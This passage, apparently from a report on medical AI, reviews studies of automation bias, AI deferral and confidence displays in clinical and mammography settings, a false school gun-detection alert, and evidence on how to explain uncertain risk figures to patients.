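Tests of deferral that use old records, such as CoDoC's, assume that clinicians would give the same verdict if they knew that an AI had deferred. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption on 259 clinicians and found that it doesn't fully hold. When the AI deferred, the clinicians left more sick patients untreated than when they had no AI.

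### Treating patients after the AI defers

The clinicians worked at hospitals in nine US states, and about three-quarters were physicians. Each read nine cases from a set of 45, all based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't keep up with the body's needs. The three common causes are pneumonia, treated with antibiotics; heart failure, treated with fluid-removing drugs; and COPD (a chronic lung disease), treated with steroids. A patient can have any combination of them or none. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to decide on the true causes.

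The first three cases came without AI. In the other six, an AI gave each possible cause a score from 0 to 100, and a score of at least 50 meant that cause was probably present. Three of these six cases included at least one score that was probably wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and the other 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of the scores that were probably wrong.

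This deferral rule was unrealistically good because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to hide. They wanted to separate people's reactions to deferral from the quality of the rule. They also hid a few correct scores to make the rule less perfect. Before continuing, clinicians in the deferral group had to confirm that a deferral meant the patient might or might not have the condition.

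The table shows how clinicians did on the conditions that the AI got wrong or deferred. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from working without AI.

| | No AI | AI's prediction shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50%* | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55%* | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41%* | 42%* |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53%* | 62% |
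| Healthy on this point, but diagnosed | 28% | 44%* | 21% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |

The column for predictions shown illustrates automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when it is wrong. When the AI deferred, the extra unneeded treatments disappeared, but clinicians still missed 42% of needed treatments, about as many as when it showed them a wrong prediction.

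There are reasons to be cautious about the rise from 31% to 42%. Jabbour and colleagues registered diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome before collecting data, and deferral restored it almost completely. The rise in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, was not significant. Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, and no group continued without AI, so tiredness could explain part of the change. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since clinicians in the deferral group missed slightly fewer treatments than before on the conditions the AI got right.

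Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had just confirmed that it didn't mean that. Or they may have given more weight to whatever came to mind most easily. If the screen showed a high score for heart failure and nothing for pneumonia, they would think of heart failure more readily. The second explanation would fit an earlier experiment they cite, on a wildlife conservation task, in which the AI hid either all of its output or none of it. In that experiment, deferral reduced the harm from wrong predictions.

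Experience with such tools may help. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used one in practice and by 2 points among those who had. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the researchers didn't test whether the difference was statistically significant. More medical training didn't obviously help, as misses rose by 11 points among physicians and 10 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

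Whether a hospital would be better off with this AI also depends on the 107 of 135 predictions it got right. On those, clinicians in the deferral group missed 11% of needed treatments, compared with 15% without AI, and gave 16% of unneeded ones, compared with 23%. If needed treatments were split between right and wrong predictions in the same proportion as the predictions themselves, the 11-point rise in missed treatments when the AI was wrong, about a fifth of the time, would roughly cancel the 4-point fall when it was right. Clinicians would then miss about as many needed treatments as before and give fewer unneeded ones. A real deferral rule would do worse because it can't look up the true diagnosis.

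Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in respiratory failure. If so, the threshold for acting is low, and a deferral should lead to more testing or treatment. A message such as "pneumonia not assessed; this hospital gives antibiotics until a doctor rules it out" would make that explicit. The study didn't test such wording.

### Telling readers which AI results to trust

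A system can also show its prediction and state how reliable that prediction is. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a mammography study that Kim, Bahl and colleagues presented at the 2026 annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. Their software sorts scans into three zones. The AI's positive results are reliable in the rule-in zone, and its negative results are reliable in the rule-out zone. In the uncertain zone, the software advises radiologists to rely on their own judgment.

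| | No AI | Standard AI | AI with three zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% (93% in the summary) |
| Share of cleared women without cancer | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

Hall gives two figures for sensitivity with the three zones, 93% and 95%. The 95% figure fits the other results better. If sensitivity were 93%, the readers' specificity would have to be about 60% higher than without AI to produce the 94.6% in the last row, but the study found no significant difference in specificity.

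The second row also shows that, without AI, a third of the women whom the readers cleared had cancer. This implies that roughly half of all the women in the test had it, compared with 0.6% in the running example. The area under the curve did not differ significantly either, although a gain of 33 points in sensitivity with no loss of specificity should raise it. This suggests that the study was small. Bahl told Hall that the idea needs larger reader studies and more diverse groups of patients.

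Readers missed fewer cancers even though the uncertain zone is a form of deferral. This does not necessarily contradict Jabbour and colleagues, because the figures cover all the scans and the gain could come entirely from the two reliable zones. Clinicians in the respiratory study also did better where the AI was right. Finding out whether radiologists miss more cancers after a deferral would require separate results for the uncertain zone.

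### What readers make of an unmarked scan

Most mammography software marks whatever scores above a cutoff and leaves the rest blank, without deferring or labeling its reliability. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied what happens when such software leaves a cancer unmarked. Ten experienced readers from the English screening program read the same 60 mammograms twice, six weeks apart, while a camera tracked their eyes. The second time, they had an AI that marked any region scoring at least 10 out of 100. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI failed to mark and 14 healthy women whose mammograms it wrongly marked.

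The readers' median sensitivity on the 14 unmarked cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, but their specificity on the 14 false alarms rose from 21% to 39%.

The second result is surprising, because a false mark should make a reader more suspicious, but the scores may explain it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the AI had placed two marks with scores of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers would have recalled the woman without AI, but only two would have with it. A low score beside a patch that already looked suspicious could easily have reassured them. If so, the readers used the stated uncertainty sensibly and went wrong only where the software gave them no number.

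Eye tracking showed that readers fixed their gaze slightly less often on scans with unmarked cancers, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) attributes the undetected cancers to reduced search effort. That can hardly be the whole explanation, because fixations fell by only 6% while detection fell by nearly half. Some readers probably looked at the tumor and dismissed it because it wasn't marked.

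Two-thirds of the women in this test had cancer, which also affects the numbers. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* shows the size of this effect in a set of 758 mammograms. Radiologists flagged 34% of them in ordinary screening, while other radiologists flagged 59% of the same scans in a study where half the women had cancer. With AI support, the study's radiologists flagged 46%, and their sensitivity fell from 84% to 78% while their specificity rose from 67% to 85%. So the AI partly returned readers to their normal habits. The same thing may have happened in Taib and colleagues' study, where the 71% without AI is probably higher than those readers would manage on a working day, but it can't easily account for a fall of 32 points.

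The damage also depends on how often the AI misses a cancer. In the running example, it misses six of 60 cancers. If radiologists would find 71% of those six without AI and 39% with it, the clinic misses about two more cancers per 10,000 women. The AI would make up for this if its marks helped radiologists find 4% more of the other 54. This is plausible because in another eye-tracking study, reported by RSNA (2025), AI support made radiologists more accurate and drew their attention to suspicious areas.

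Taib and colleagues want vendors to choose cutoffs that leave fewer cancers unmarked without adding more marks. These aims conflict because, for a given AI, a lower cutoff finds more cancers only by marking more regions. Marks also take time to read. AuntMinnie reports a median reading time of 25 seconds for scans with no marks and 34 seconds for scans with four or more. A simpler change might be to show a number on scans that would otherwise be blank. A radiologist who reads "highest score on this scan: 9; cutoff: 10" has a reason to keep looking that an unmarked image doesn't provide.

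### Flags that radiologists dismiss

Radiologists can rely too much on an AI when it flags nothing and still give too little weight to the cases it does flag. ScreenTrustCAD, a trial of about 55,000 women at a Stockholm hospital, used an AI as a third reader alongside two radiologists. Radiologists then decided together which of the women flagged by any of the three to recall. *Study finds radiologists less likely to recall breast cancer cases* (Iversen, 2025) gives the recall rates and the share of recalled women who had cancer. The last column is the product of the two.

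| Who flagged the scan | Recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |

Women flagged only by a radiologist were three times as likely to be recalled for more tests as women flagged only by the AI. Yet among those recalled, women flagged by the AI were over six times as likely to have cancer. The pattern was similar for invasive cancers alone, which were found in 13% of the women recalled after an AI flag and 3.07% of those recalled after a radiologist's, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*. In AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers conclude that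 radiologists rely differently on an AI than on a colleague, and that trials may therefore underestimate AI's potential in screening.

The radiologists recalled only one in 22 of the women whom the AI alone had flagged, presumably the most suspicious cases. Recalling more of them would probably have found cancer in fewer than 22% of the additional women. To show that the radiologists should have recalled more, one would have to know the chance of cancer in the next most suspicious case and compare it with the threshold for recall. But even with so few recalls, flags from the AI alone led to the detection of twice as many cancers per flag as flags from a single radiologist, so the radiologists probably didn't hold both kinds of flag to the same standard.

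Radiologists took a different kind of AI alert more seriously in Germany's screening program. The software there has a "safety net" that prompts radiologists to look again when they call a scan normal but the AI rates it highly suspicious. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists saw this alert on 2,233 of 260,739 examinations and accepted it on 1,077. About 24% of the alerts led to a recall, five times the rate for lone AI flags in Stockholm, and about one in 11 (204) led to a cancer diagnosis. The alert appeared on fewer than one scan in 100, and a warning is easier to believe when it is rare and often right. The alert also reached radiologists while the scan was still on the screen.

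The German software labels other scans "normal", which is more explicit than leaving them blank. Radiologists who saw the label still referred 5.2% of these scans for discussion with colleagues, about the same as the 5.1% of comparable scans they referred without seeing it. They found fewer cancers through these referrals when they saw the label (1.3 per 10,000 scans) than when they didn't (2.3 per 10,000), which could be a sign of automation bias. But the study wasn't randomized, the rates are based on 20 cancers in one group and 25 in the other, and radiologists seem to have used the AI more on scans that were easy to clear.

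### Can a better display prevent misplaced trust?

Thomas Dratsch, who led a 2023 study of automation bias in mammography, was among those who suggested showing a confidence level with each result, TechTarget reported at the time. His team also proposed explaining to users how the AI reasons and making sure clinicians feel accountable for their own decisions.

Training alone doesn't seem to be enough to keep physicians from being misled by an AI's errors. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, summarizes a trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues of 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. A randomly chosen half got suggestions without errors. The others got suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant mistakes, and they scored significantly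 lower on diagnostic reasoning. Only about 70% of each group chose to consult the chatbot, so the difference in average scores probably understates the effect of reading a wrong suggestion. The physicians knew that language models make errors but had no way to tell which answers contained them.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Lahore University of Management Sciences' registry entry for a follow-up trial, describes a plan to test a two-part nudge with 50 physicians using ChatGPT-5.1. One part tells physicians how accurate the model generally is, to anchor their expectations, and the other is a color-coded confidence signal for each case. Because physicians get both parts together, a good result won't show which one worked. The colors can help only if the model is usually less confident when it is wrong. A green signal beside a wrong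 diagnosis would probably make automation bias worse, since people tend to rely too much on an overconfident AI.

Another registered trial, NCT07457840, tests how to present the probability itself. UCSF's *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems* sets out the design, which the University of California, San Francisco, has not yet started recruiting for. It calls for 100 clinicians to read eight cases of chest pain or breathlessness and estimate the probability of five possible diagnoses, first from the patient's history and again after seeing the AI's output. The output comes in four formats, because the trial varies two features independently:

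- The AI gives either its own probability or an updated version of the clinician's first estimate.
- The figure comes either alone or with a 95% confidence interval.

Half of the AI's predictions will be deliberately misleading.

The software converts the clinician's estimate to odds and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the AI's evidence points toward the disease. Suppose the ratio for a clot in the lung is 6. A doctor who starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9, which become 6 to 9, or a probability of 40%. A doctor who starts at 1% ends at about 6%. This format keeps doctors from correcting for prevalence twice. It could also limit the damage from misleading output. If the ratio of 6 is wrong, the doctor who was nearly sure there was no clot sees 6%, whereas an ordinary display might show every doctor 40%. But a doctor whose first estimate is badly wrong gets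 less help when the AI is right.

The trial has enough participants to detect an overall effect of either feature on diagnostic accuracy. The answer to its secondary question, whether the formats protect doctors from misleading predictions, is likely to be less certain. The intervals may make little difference to decisions unless doctors have a third option, such as another test.

### When the reader fears a lawsuit

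Clinicians also have to think about how a decision will look afterward. In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked US adults to imagine being jurors in a malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. More of them sided with the patient if an AI had flagged the abnormality than if the radiologist had worked without AI. If the AI had missed it too, only slightly fewer sided with the patient than if there had been no AI.

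Telling the mock jurors the AI's error rate tended to help the radiologist. If half of an AI's flags are false alarms, overruling one seems less careless. If an AI that rarely misses anything also missed this abnormality, it was probably hard to see. Without those figures, jurors may assume that a flag is nearly always right. In the running example, 88 of every 100 flags are false alarms, so a radiologist who dismisses one is usually correct.

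This gives radiologists a reason to recall women they would otherwise have cleared, since the software records every flag they overrule. The women bear the burden of those extra recalls. The Stockholm radiologists evidently felt little such pressure, since they dismissed 95% of the flags that only the AI had raised. But Swedish patients usually claim compensation from a no-fault insurance scheme and rarely need to prove that a doctor was negligent, so American radiologists might behave differently with the same software.

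A reported probability could help or hurt a radiologist in court. "3% chance of cancer" is damaging if the woman has cancer and nobody tells the jury the usual threshold. If the record also shows that the program offers biopsies only above 5%, the radiologist can point to a policy that predates the case. This is a guess based on a related finding by Bernstein and colleagues, who tested error rates rather than thresholds and found that jurors judged the radiologist more fairly when they knew the error rates.

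### A canceled alert that still brought armed police

Uncertainty can also get lost between the person who reviews an alert and the person who acts on it. In October 2025, security software at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged an object on a student as a possible gun. The student was sitting outside after football practice and had been eating a bag of chips. The software, from Omnilert, scans camera footage and sends suspicious images to people for review.

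The principal told parents that the school district's security department had reviewed the alert and canceled it after confirming that there was no weapon. But the principal, who had received the original alert and apparently didn't realize that it had been canceled, reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct for support. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed the student, searched him and found no weapon.

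The software flagged a picture that might show a gun. Reviewers correctly concluded that it didn't and changed the alert's status in the system, but the principal didn't learn of this in time to stop the report. The principal passed on a concern about a weapon, and by the time the officers got out of their cars, they were responding to a student who might be armed. The doubt was lost without anyone lying or exaggerating, because each person passed on only the alarm.

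As in cancer screening, most alarms will be false, but the follow-up here is far more dangerous than an ultrasound. Police who point guns at a teenager can kill the teenager within seconds, while a real gunman may kill many people if the police wait. Because either error can be deadly, a quick check by a person is very valuable, but only if the police response depends on its result.

The district could have alerted the principal only after the reviewers had confirmed the threat, though that would add some delay in a real emergency. If the principal needs to know immediately, the district could say in the alert that the review is still open, send any cancellation to everyone who received the alert, and require them to acknowledge it. The responding officer also needs to know whether a person has seen a gun or only software has flagged one, because that determines whether the officer walks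 up and asks a question or arrives with a weapon drawn.

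## How should an uncertain finding be explained to the patient?

The patient is usually the last to hear about an alarm, but she has to agree to the follow-up. A woman with a flagged mammogram who thinks her 12% chance of cancer is 90% can't choose sensibly between having a biopsy, refusing it, postponing it or asking for an ultrasound first. Psychologists worked out much of how to present such numbers long before AI read scans. How to tell patients about the AI itself is a newer question, with much less evidence.

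### Formats that people understand

Even doctors struggle to interpret a positive test. In 2007 Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues described a training session for 160 gynecologists. At the start, the doctors had to choose a woman's chance of cancer after a positive mammogram from four options. They knew that 1% of women had cancer, that the test caught 90% of cancers, and that it wrongly flagged 9% of healthy women. The right answer was about 1 in 10, but only 21% chose it, slightly fewer than the 25% expected from guessing. Most chose 81% or 90%.

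The gynecologists then learned to use natural frequencies, which are counts of people from one starting group, like those in the running example's table. Of 1,000 women, about 98 test positive, and 9 of those have cancer. After the lesson, 87% of the gynecologists got the answer right. Physicians did less well with natural frequencies in an earlier experiment by Ulrich Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998). When 48 physicians worked through four diagnostic problems, they solved 10% of those stated as probabilities and 46% of those stated as natural frequencies.

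In both experiments, people had to calculate something. An AI advisor can do the calculation and report the 12%, so natural frequencies may help less. In a 2011 trial with nearly 3,000 US adults, Steven Woloshin and Lisa Schwartz found that people understood the benefits and harms of drugs slightly better from plain percentages. A message can give both, as in "12 out of 100 women (12%)".

Every risk in the explanation should have the same denominator. David Grimes and Gillian Snively (1999) asked 633 women which of two risks was larger. When the risks were written as 2.6 and 8.9 per 1,000, 73% answered correctly, but only 56% did when the same risks were written as 1 in 384 and 1 in 112. Large numerators can also mislead. Kimihiko Yamagishi (1997) found that people rated a cancer as riskier when it killed 1,286 of every 10,000 people than when it killed 24.14 of every 100, although the second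 is almost twice as deadly.

Relative risks cause a different problem, because they hide how common the outcome is. Tamoxifen lowers the risk of breast cancer by about 31%, according to a 2019 review by Heidi Nelson and colleagues for the US Preventive Services Task Force. The drug also nearly doubles the risk of a blood clot in a vein and more than doubles the risk of cancer of the womb lining. Someone writing a leaflet could make it sound wonderful or terrible by choosing which of these figures to include. Absolute numbers let a woman weigh the benefit against the harms. For every 1,000 women over five years, the review found 7 fewer invasive breast cancers, 5 more clots and 4 more cancers of the womb lining.

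People also react differently to the same fact stated as a gain or a loss. In 1982, Barbara McNeil, Stephen Pauker and colleagues asked patients, radiologists and business students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery offered better long-term survival but carried an immediate risk of death. When shown how many people survived, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% when shown how many died. The wording affected radiologists at least as much as patients. Stating both numbers, as in "12 have cancer and 88 do not", avoids pushing the reader either way.

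Patients misjudge a risk most when it is described only in words. Peter Knapp and colleagues (2004) told 120 heart patients about side effects of a statin, using either official European wording or a number. Patients who read that constipation was "common" put its likelihood at 34% on average, while those who read the true figure, 2.5%, put it at 8%. For pancreatitis, which was "rare" (0.04%), the averages were 18% and 2%. Similarly, a radiologist who writes "unlikely" may mean 1%, while the patient may take it to mean 20%. The word can stay if a number comes with it, though even the patients who saw numbers overestimated the risks.

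### Should the patient also get a range?

The ovarian tumor models showed that equally good models can give the same patient very different risk estimates. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue for quantifying this uncertainty for every model but advise against giving it to patients by default.

In one example, they built two models of the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack, one from 40,830 patients and the other from 500 of them. The small model gave one person a 24% risk, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 58%. Anyone shown only the 24% would not know how uncertain it was. Accounting for uncertainty can even change the best estimate. In another example, a man would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The usual calculation gives him 5.1%, but averaging over all the plausible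 versions of the model gives 4.7%, so he should decline. The software should make this correction, and the man can benefit from it without being told.

Part of the case for telling patients about uncertainty comes from patients themselves. One member of a group for people affected by Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant's estimate of a "70% chance of survival" and wondered how reliable it had been. This person thought that knowing the range might have led to different treatment, but accepted that others might not want to know, particularly if only one treatment was available.

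The argument against giving patients a range is that a single figure, such as a 30% risk, is already hard to grasp. Riley and colleagues suggest telling the patient that, of 100 people like them, the model predicts 30 will die within five years and 70 will be alive. The patient still doesn't know which group they will be in, and a range adds uncertainty about how many people are in each group. International standards for patient decision aids also urge caution, because this second kind of uncertainty can be distressing and nobody has established the best way to explain it.

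Giving patients a numerical range may reduce their trust less than people fear. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people and found that a numerical range lowered trust in a figure only slightly, while a vague statement that the figure was uncertain lowered it more. But those figures were about topics such as unemployment and migration, where a reader has less at stake than in a biopsy result.

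A sensible rule is to mention the range when it could change what the patient does. If every plausible estimate for a woman lies between 8% and 16%, and the program offers biopsies above 2%, the range doesn't change the recommendation. If the estimates run from 1% to 40%, the doctor should tell her that the software's estimates are uncertain for her type of scan and that a radiologist should look at it before any biopsy. The patient's preferences also matter. Riley and colleagues imagine a man with a 0.5% risk of prostate cancer and an interval that extends to 10%. A man of 85 in poor health might be comfortable ignoring the upper end, but a healthy man of 40 might want another test. The doctor should therefore always have the range in case the patient asks.

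### When the AI explains its reasoning

Many products give reasons for a result, which are meant to help people judge whether to believe it. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested this idea on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

Each lay person looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Everyone saw its answer, and the researchers randomly assigned people to one of four ways of presenting it. The table shows how people's accuracy changed, in percentage points, compared with judging alone.

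| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map of the areas that mattered | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether or not it was right. Even explanations that dermatologists rated as poor were persuasive. When the AI was wrong, the written explanations also made people's confidence a worse guide to their accuracy. A typical misleading explanation applied real melanoma criteria, such as an asymmetrical shape, to a mole that only partly met them.

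Overall, the explanations still helped more, raising accuracy by 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the confidence score alone. Based on the figures in the table, they would help more with any AI that is right more than about 58% of the time. But this comparison gives missing a melanoma the same weight as mistaking a harmless mole for one, even though a missed melanoma can kill. Most of the improvement across the study came from people recognizing harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11 points. Since half the photographs showed melanomas, accuracy on those can have risen by only about one point.

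The bare answer included a confidence score, but people still lost 14.6 points when it was wrong. This suggests that a percentage beside a diagnosis may not be enough to protect patients. Xu and colleagues suggest that products for the public show uncertainty case by case, or show similar photographs to encourage active comparison. But their results give little support for showing similar photographs, which did more harm than the confidence score when the AI was wrong.

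The physicians had a harder task. They typed in their diagnoses for 12 cases drawn from a wide range of skin diseases, and without AI their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI's answer with a confidence score raised this by about 26 points and written explanations raised it by about 18, but the difference between the two could be due to chance. Wrong answers from the AI barely affected the physicians. Xu and colleagues credit the physicians' training, but their accuracy without AI was already so low that wrong answers could hardly reduce it. Expertise probably does help, though, because 320 medical students who did the same task followed the AI more than the physicians did.

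Physicians were affected too. When they saw the AI's explanation before giving their own diagnosis, the share who were right only on cases the AI got right rose by 19 percentage points. The researchers therefore recommend asking for the user's own view first, an idea Zewe also reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. This suits doctors better than patients, who usually have no view of a mammogram to give. The language model in the study, GPT-4V, is also old, and the researchers' instructions may have made it sound more confident than necessary. A newer model told to list the evidence against its answer might mislead people less, or it might just be more convincing.

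### Telling a patient that the AI and the radiologist disagree

Pesapane and colleagues (2026) asked 600 women having mammograms in Milan to consider a case where the radiologist calls a mammogram normal but the AI flags it. Each woman read one of four hypothetical reports, all with a normal reading from the radiologist. The European Society of Radiology's *Research Presentation Session* gives the results.

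| | No disagreement | AI flag, no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the radiologist (0–100) | 90.1 | 73.0 |
| Worried | 16.0% | 58.0% |
| Would seek a second opinion | 8.7% | 50.0% |
| Would consider legal action | 38.7% | 60.7% |

A short note about how often the AI raises false alarms cut the share of worried women from 58% to 25.3% and largely preserved trust, according to EMJ's *Patient Trust Drops with Discordant AI Mammography*. Mock jurors who learned the AI's error rate reacted similarly.

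The study treated less worry as a better outcome, which made sense because the flag in its scenario was a false alarm, but a real patient can't know whether hers is. In the Stockholm trial, radiologists found cancer in 10 of every 1,000 women flagged only by the AI, even though they recalled very few of them. A note that says only "the software is often wrong" would leave out that risk. A more honest note would say how many women with this combination of readings turn out to have cancer, and what the clinic will do about it. The women in the study also reported what they thought they would do, which may differ from what they would do if they received a real letter.

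Hiding a disagreement between the physician and the AI would avoid worrying the patient, but it would go against what patients say they want. In *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, a survey at one center, 201 of 222 patients said that a physician who disagrees with the AI should fully explain why.

Patients may also need to hear who is responsible for the decision. In *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*, Gökmen and Demir Gökmen (2026) randomly assigned 120 patients awaiting surgery in Ağrı, Türkiye, to a five- to seven-minute conversation with a nurse about either AI or routine preparation for surgery. In the AI conversation, the nurse explained that AI may support clinicians but doesn't replace them, that the care team remains responsible, and that information from AI is often general or uncertain and needs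 interpreting for each patient. Patients who had this conversation then scored 2.6 points lower on an anxiety scale than the other group, after adjustment for their initial scores, and felt more in control.

Anxiety fell by at least two points in 48 of the 60 patients who heard about AI and in one of the other 60. That is a surprisingly large difference for a short talk about a technology that nobody was using in these patients' care. Patients and nurses knew which conversation they were having, and patients filled in the questionnaire right after it, so some may have given the answers they thought the nurse wanted. The researchers acknowledge this and don't claim any lasting benefit. Given these results, a sentence about responsibility seems worth including because it takes almost no time, but the trial didn't test whether patients understood a risk or made a better decision.

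### A risk score sold directly to patients

Since 2026, American women have been able to buy an AI estimate of their breast cancer risk without waiting for a clinic to offer one. Clairity Breast analyzes an ordinary mammogram to predict the chance of developing breast cancer over the next five years, not to detect existing cancer. According to Schwitzer (2026), in *Even if AI can improve breast cancer risk prediction*, the health company Everlywell sells it for $249, and buyers don't need an order from their own doctor. The report they receive classes a risk below 1.7% as average, 1.7% to 3% as intermediate, and above 3% as high, and includes advice to discuss the result with their doctor. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classes Clairity's software as a prescription device, so presumably a clinician signs for it.

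BCRF's *A Breakthrough in Breast Cancer Prevention* (2025) notes that many women who get breast cancer have no family history or other known risk factor. Supporters say an image-based score might find some of them. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, whose guidelines many US doctors follow, now counts an AI-estimated risk of 1.7% or more as increased and links it to extra imaging and preventive treatment, according to AuntMinnie's *NCCN updates breast cancer screening guidelines*. More such products are coming, and Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears DeepHealth's AI that Can Predict Five-Year Breast Cancer Risk* (2026) reports that the agency cleared one for 3D mammograms in November.

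Kenny Lin, a family doctor quoted by Schwitzer, objects that nobody has shown that better prediction makes women healthier. In trials, tamoxifen and a similar drug, raloxifene, reduced breast cancer diagnoses but not breast cancer deaths. The trials also chose women by clinical risk factors, not by an AI score. Lin doubts that a high score will get women to exercise more or drink less. H. Gilbert Welch, a researcher at Brigham and Women's Hospital, told *The New York Times* that the extra screening can hurt people, partly through overdiagnosis. Welch would prefer a test that predicts who will die of breast cancer.

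If tamoxifen lowers every woman's risk by 31%, treating 1,000 women at the 1.7% cutoff would prevent about five cancers in five years, and treating 1,000 at 3% would prevent about nine. Either group could expect roughly five extra blood clots and four extra womb cancers, though younger women would have fewer. The drug could therefore do more harm than good at the lower cutoff. Extra imaging has a different balance of benefits and harms, so one cutoff is unlikely to suit both imaging and tamoxifen.

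The labels are also easy to misread. "High risk" sounds alarming, but 97 of 100 women with a 3% risk will not get a breast cancer diagnosis in the next five years. "Average" can be falsely comforting, and Debra Monticciolo of the American College of Radiology warned in the same article that women with low scores still need screening. Women at 1.6% and 1.8% get different labels, although their risks differ by 2 in 1,000. A woman who has heard that doctors biopsy above 2% might also think that a five-year risk of 3% means she needs a biopsy. But that threshold applies to the chance that a particular spot is cancer now, and she may have no spot to biopsy.

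Calibration matters a great deal at such low cutoffs. ESR describes a Dutch cohort of 38,742 women who developed only 69% as many cancers as the Tyrer–Cuzick model, an older questionnaire-based score, had predicted. With the same error, a woman told her risk was 2.4% would have an actual risk of about 1.7%. The Dutch result doesn't measure Clairity's accuracy, but it is a reason to ask for local calibration results before paying $249.

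As long as no trial has shown a benefit, the report should state that beside the score. It should also give the risk as a count out of 1,000, with the figure for an average woman of the same age, and describe what extra screening would be likely to find, including false alarms.

### Two letters about the same flag

In the running example, 12% of flagged women have cancer. Suppose the clinic recalls all of them for more imaging. A poor letter might read:

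> Our AI system has detected a suspicious abnormality in your left breast. Women with this result are 20 times as likely to have cancer as the average woman screened. The system is 96% accurate. Serious disease is still unlikely. Please call urgently to arrange a biopsy.

The numbers are all correct. The AI gives the right answer for 96% of women, mostly because it clears so many healthy ones, and 12% is 20 times 0.6%. But a woman who reads the letter could reasonably conclude that she has a 96% chance of cancer, and she learns nothing about the ultrasound that would probably spare her the needle. A better letter could use 100 women throughout:

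> Software that checks mammograms marked a small area in your left breast. We ask every woman with a mark like this to come back for more pictures. Out of 100 women with this mark, about 12 have breast cancer and 88 do not. The next step is an ultrasound and close-up X-rays. There is no needle, and the X-rays use a small amount of radiation. After these, we can tell about 56 of the 100 women that all is well. We ask about 20 to come back in six months, and we offer about 24 a needle biopsy, which can cause pain, bleeding or infection. About half of those 24 have cancer. About 2 of the 12 cancers may be ones that would never have caused harm, but doctors can't tell which, so they usually treat them all. You can choose to wait and have another mammogram in six months. You might avoid tests you don't need, but if you do have cancer, it could grow in that time. We recommend having the pictures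 now because they carry little risk. If you would rather wait, you can call us to book a date. A radiologist, Dr. Lee, is responsible for your result and can answer your questions.

The follow-up figures come from applying the US rates from Ho and colleagues to the 88 women without cancer and assuming that imaging leads to a biopsy for all 12 women with cancer. The overdiagnosis figure is Ryser and colleagues' estimate. A clinic would have to substitute its own numbers. If a radiologist dismisses some flags before the letters go out, the chance of cancer among the remaining women will be higher than 12%. The letter gives no range because an ultrasound would be worthwhile at any plausible chance of cancer.

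If a woman's ultrasound leaves her with a 3% chance of cancer, just above a 2% biopsy threshold, the next letter should give much more space to waiting, because she could reasonably choose either that or a biopsy. No trial has tested this wording. Before sending the letter out, a clinic could try it on a few dozen women and ask each one how many of the 100 women have cancer and what happens if she waits.

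## How well do chatbots and medical language models convey uncertainty?

A mammography AI gives every scan a score, which a clinic can check against biopsy results. A chatbot answers in sentences, and it may write "this is probably a tension headache" without having calculated the probability of that diagnosis. Anyone who wants to measure its confidence must first find a way to get a number from it.

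### Three ways to get a confidence figure

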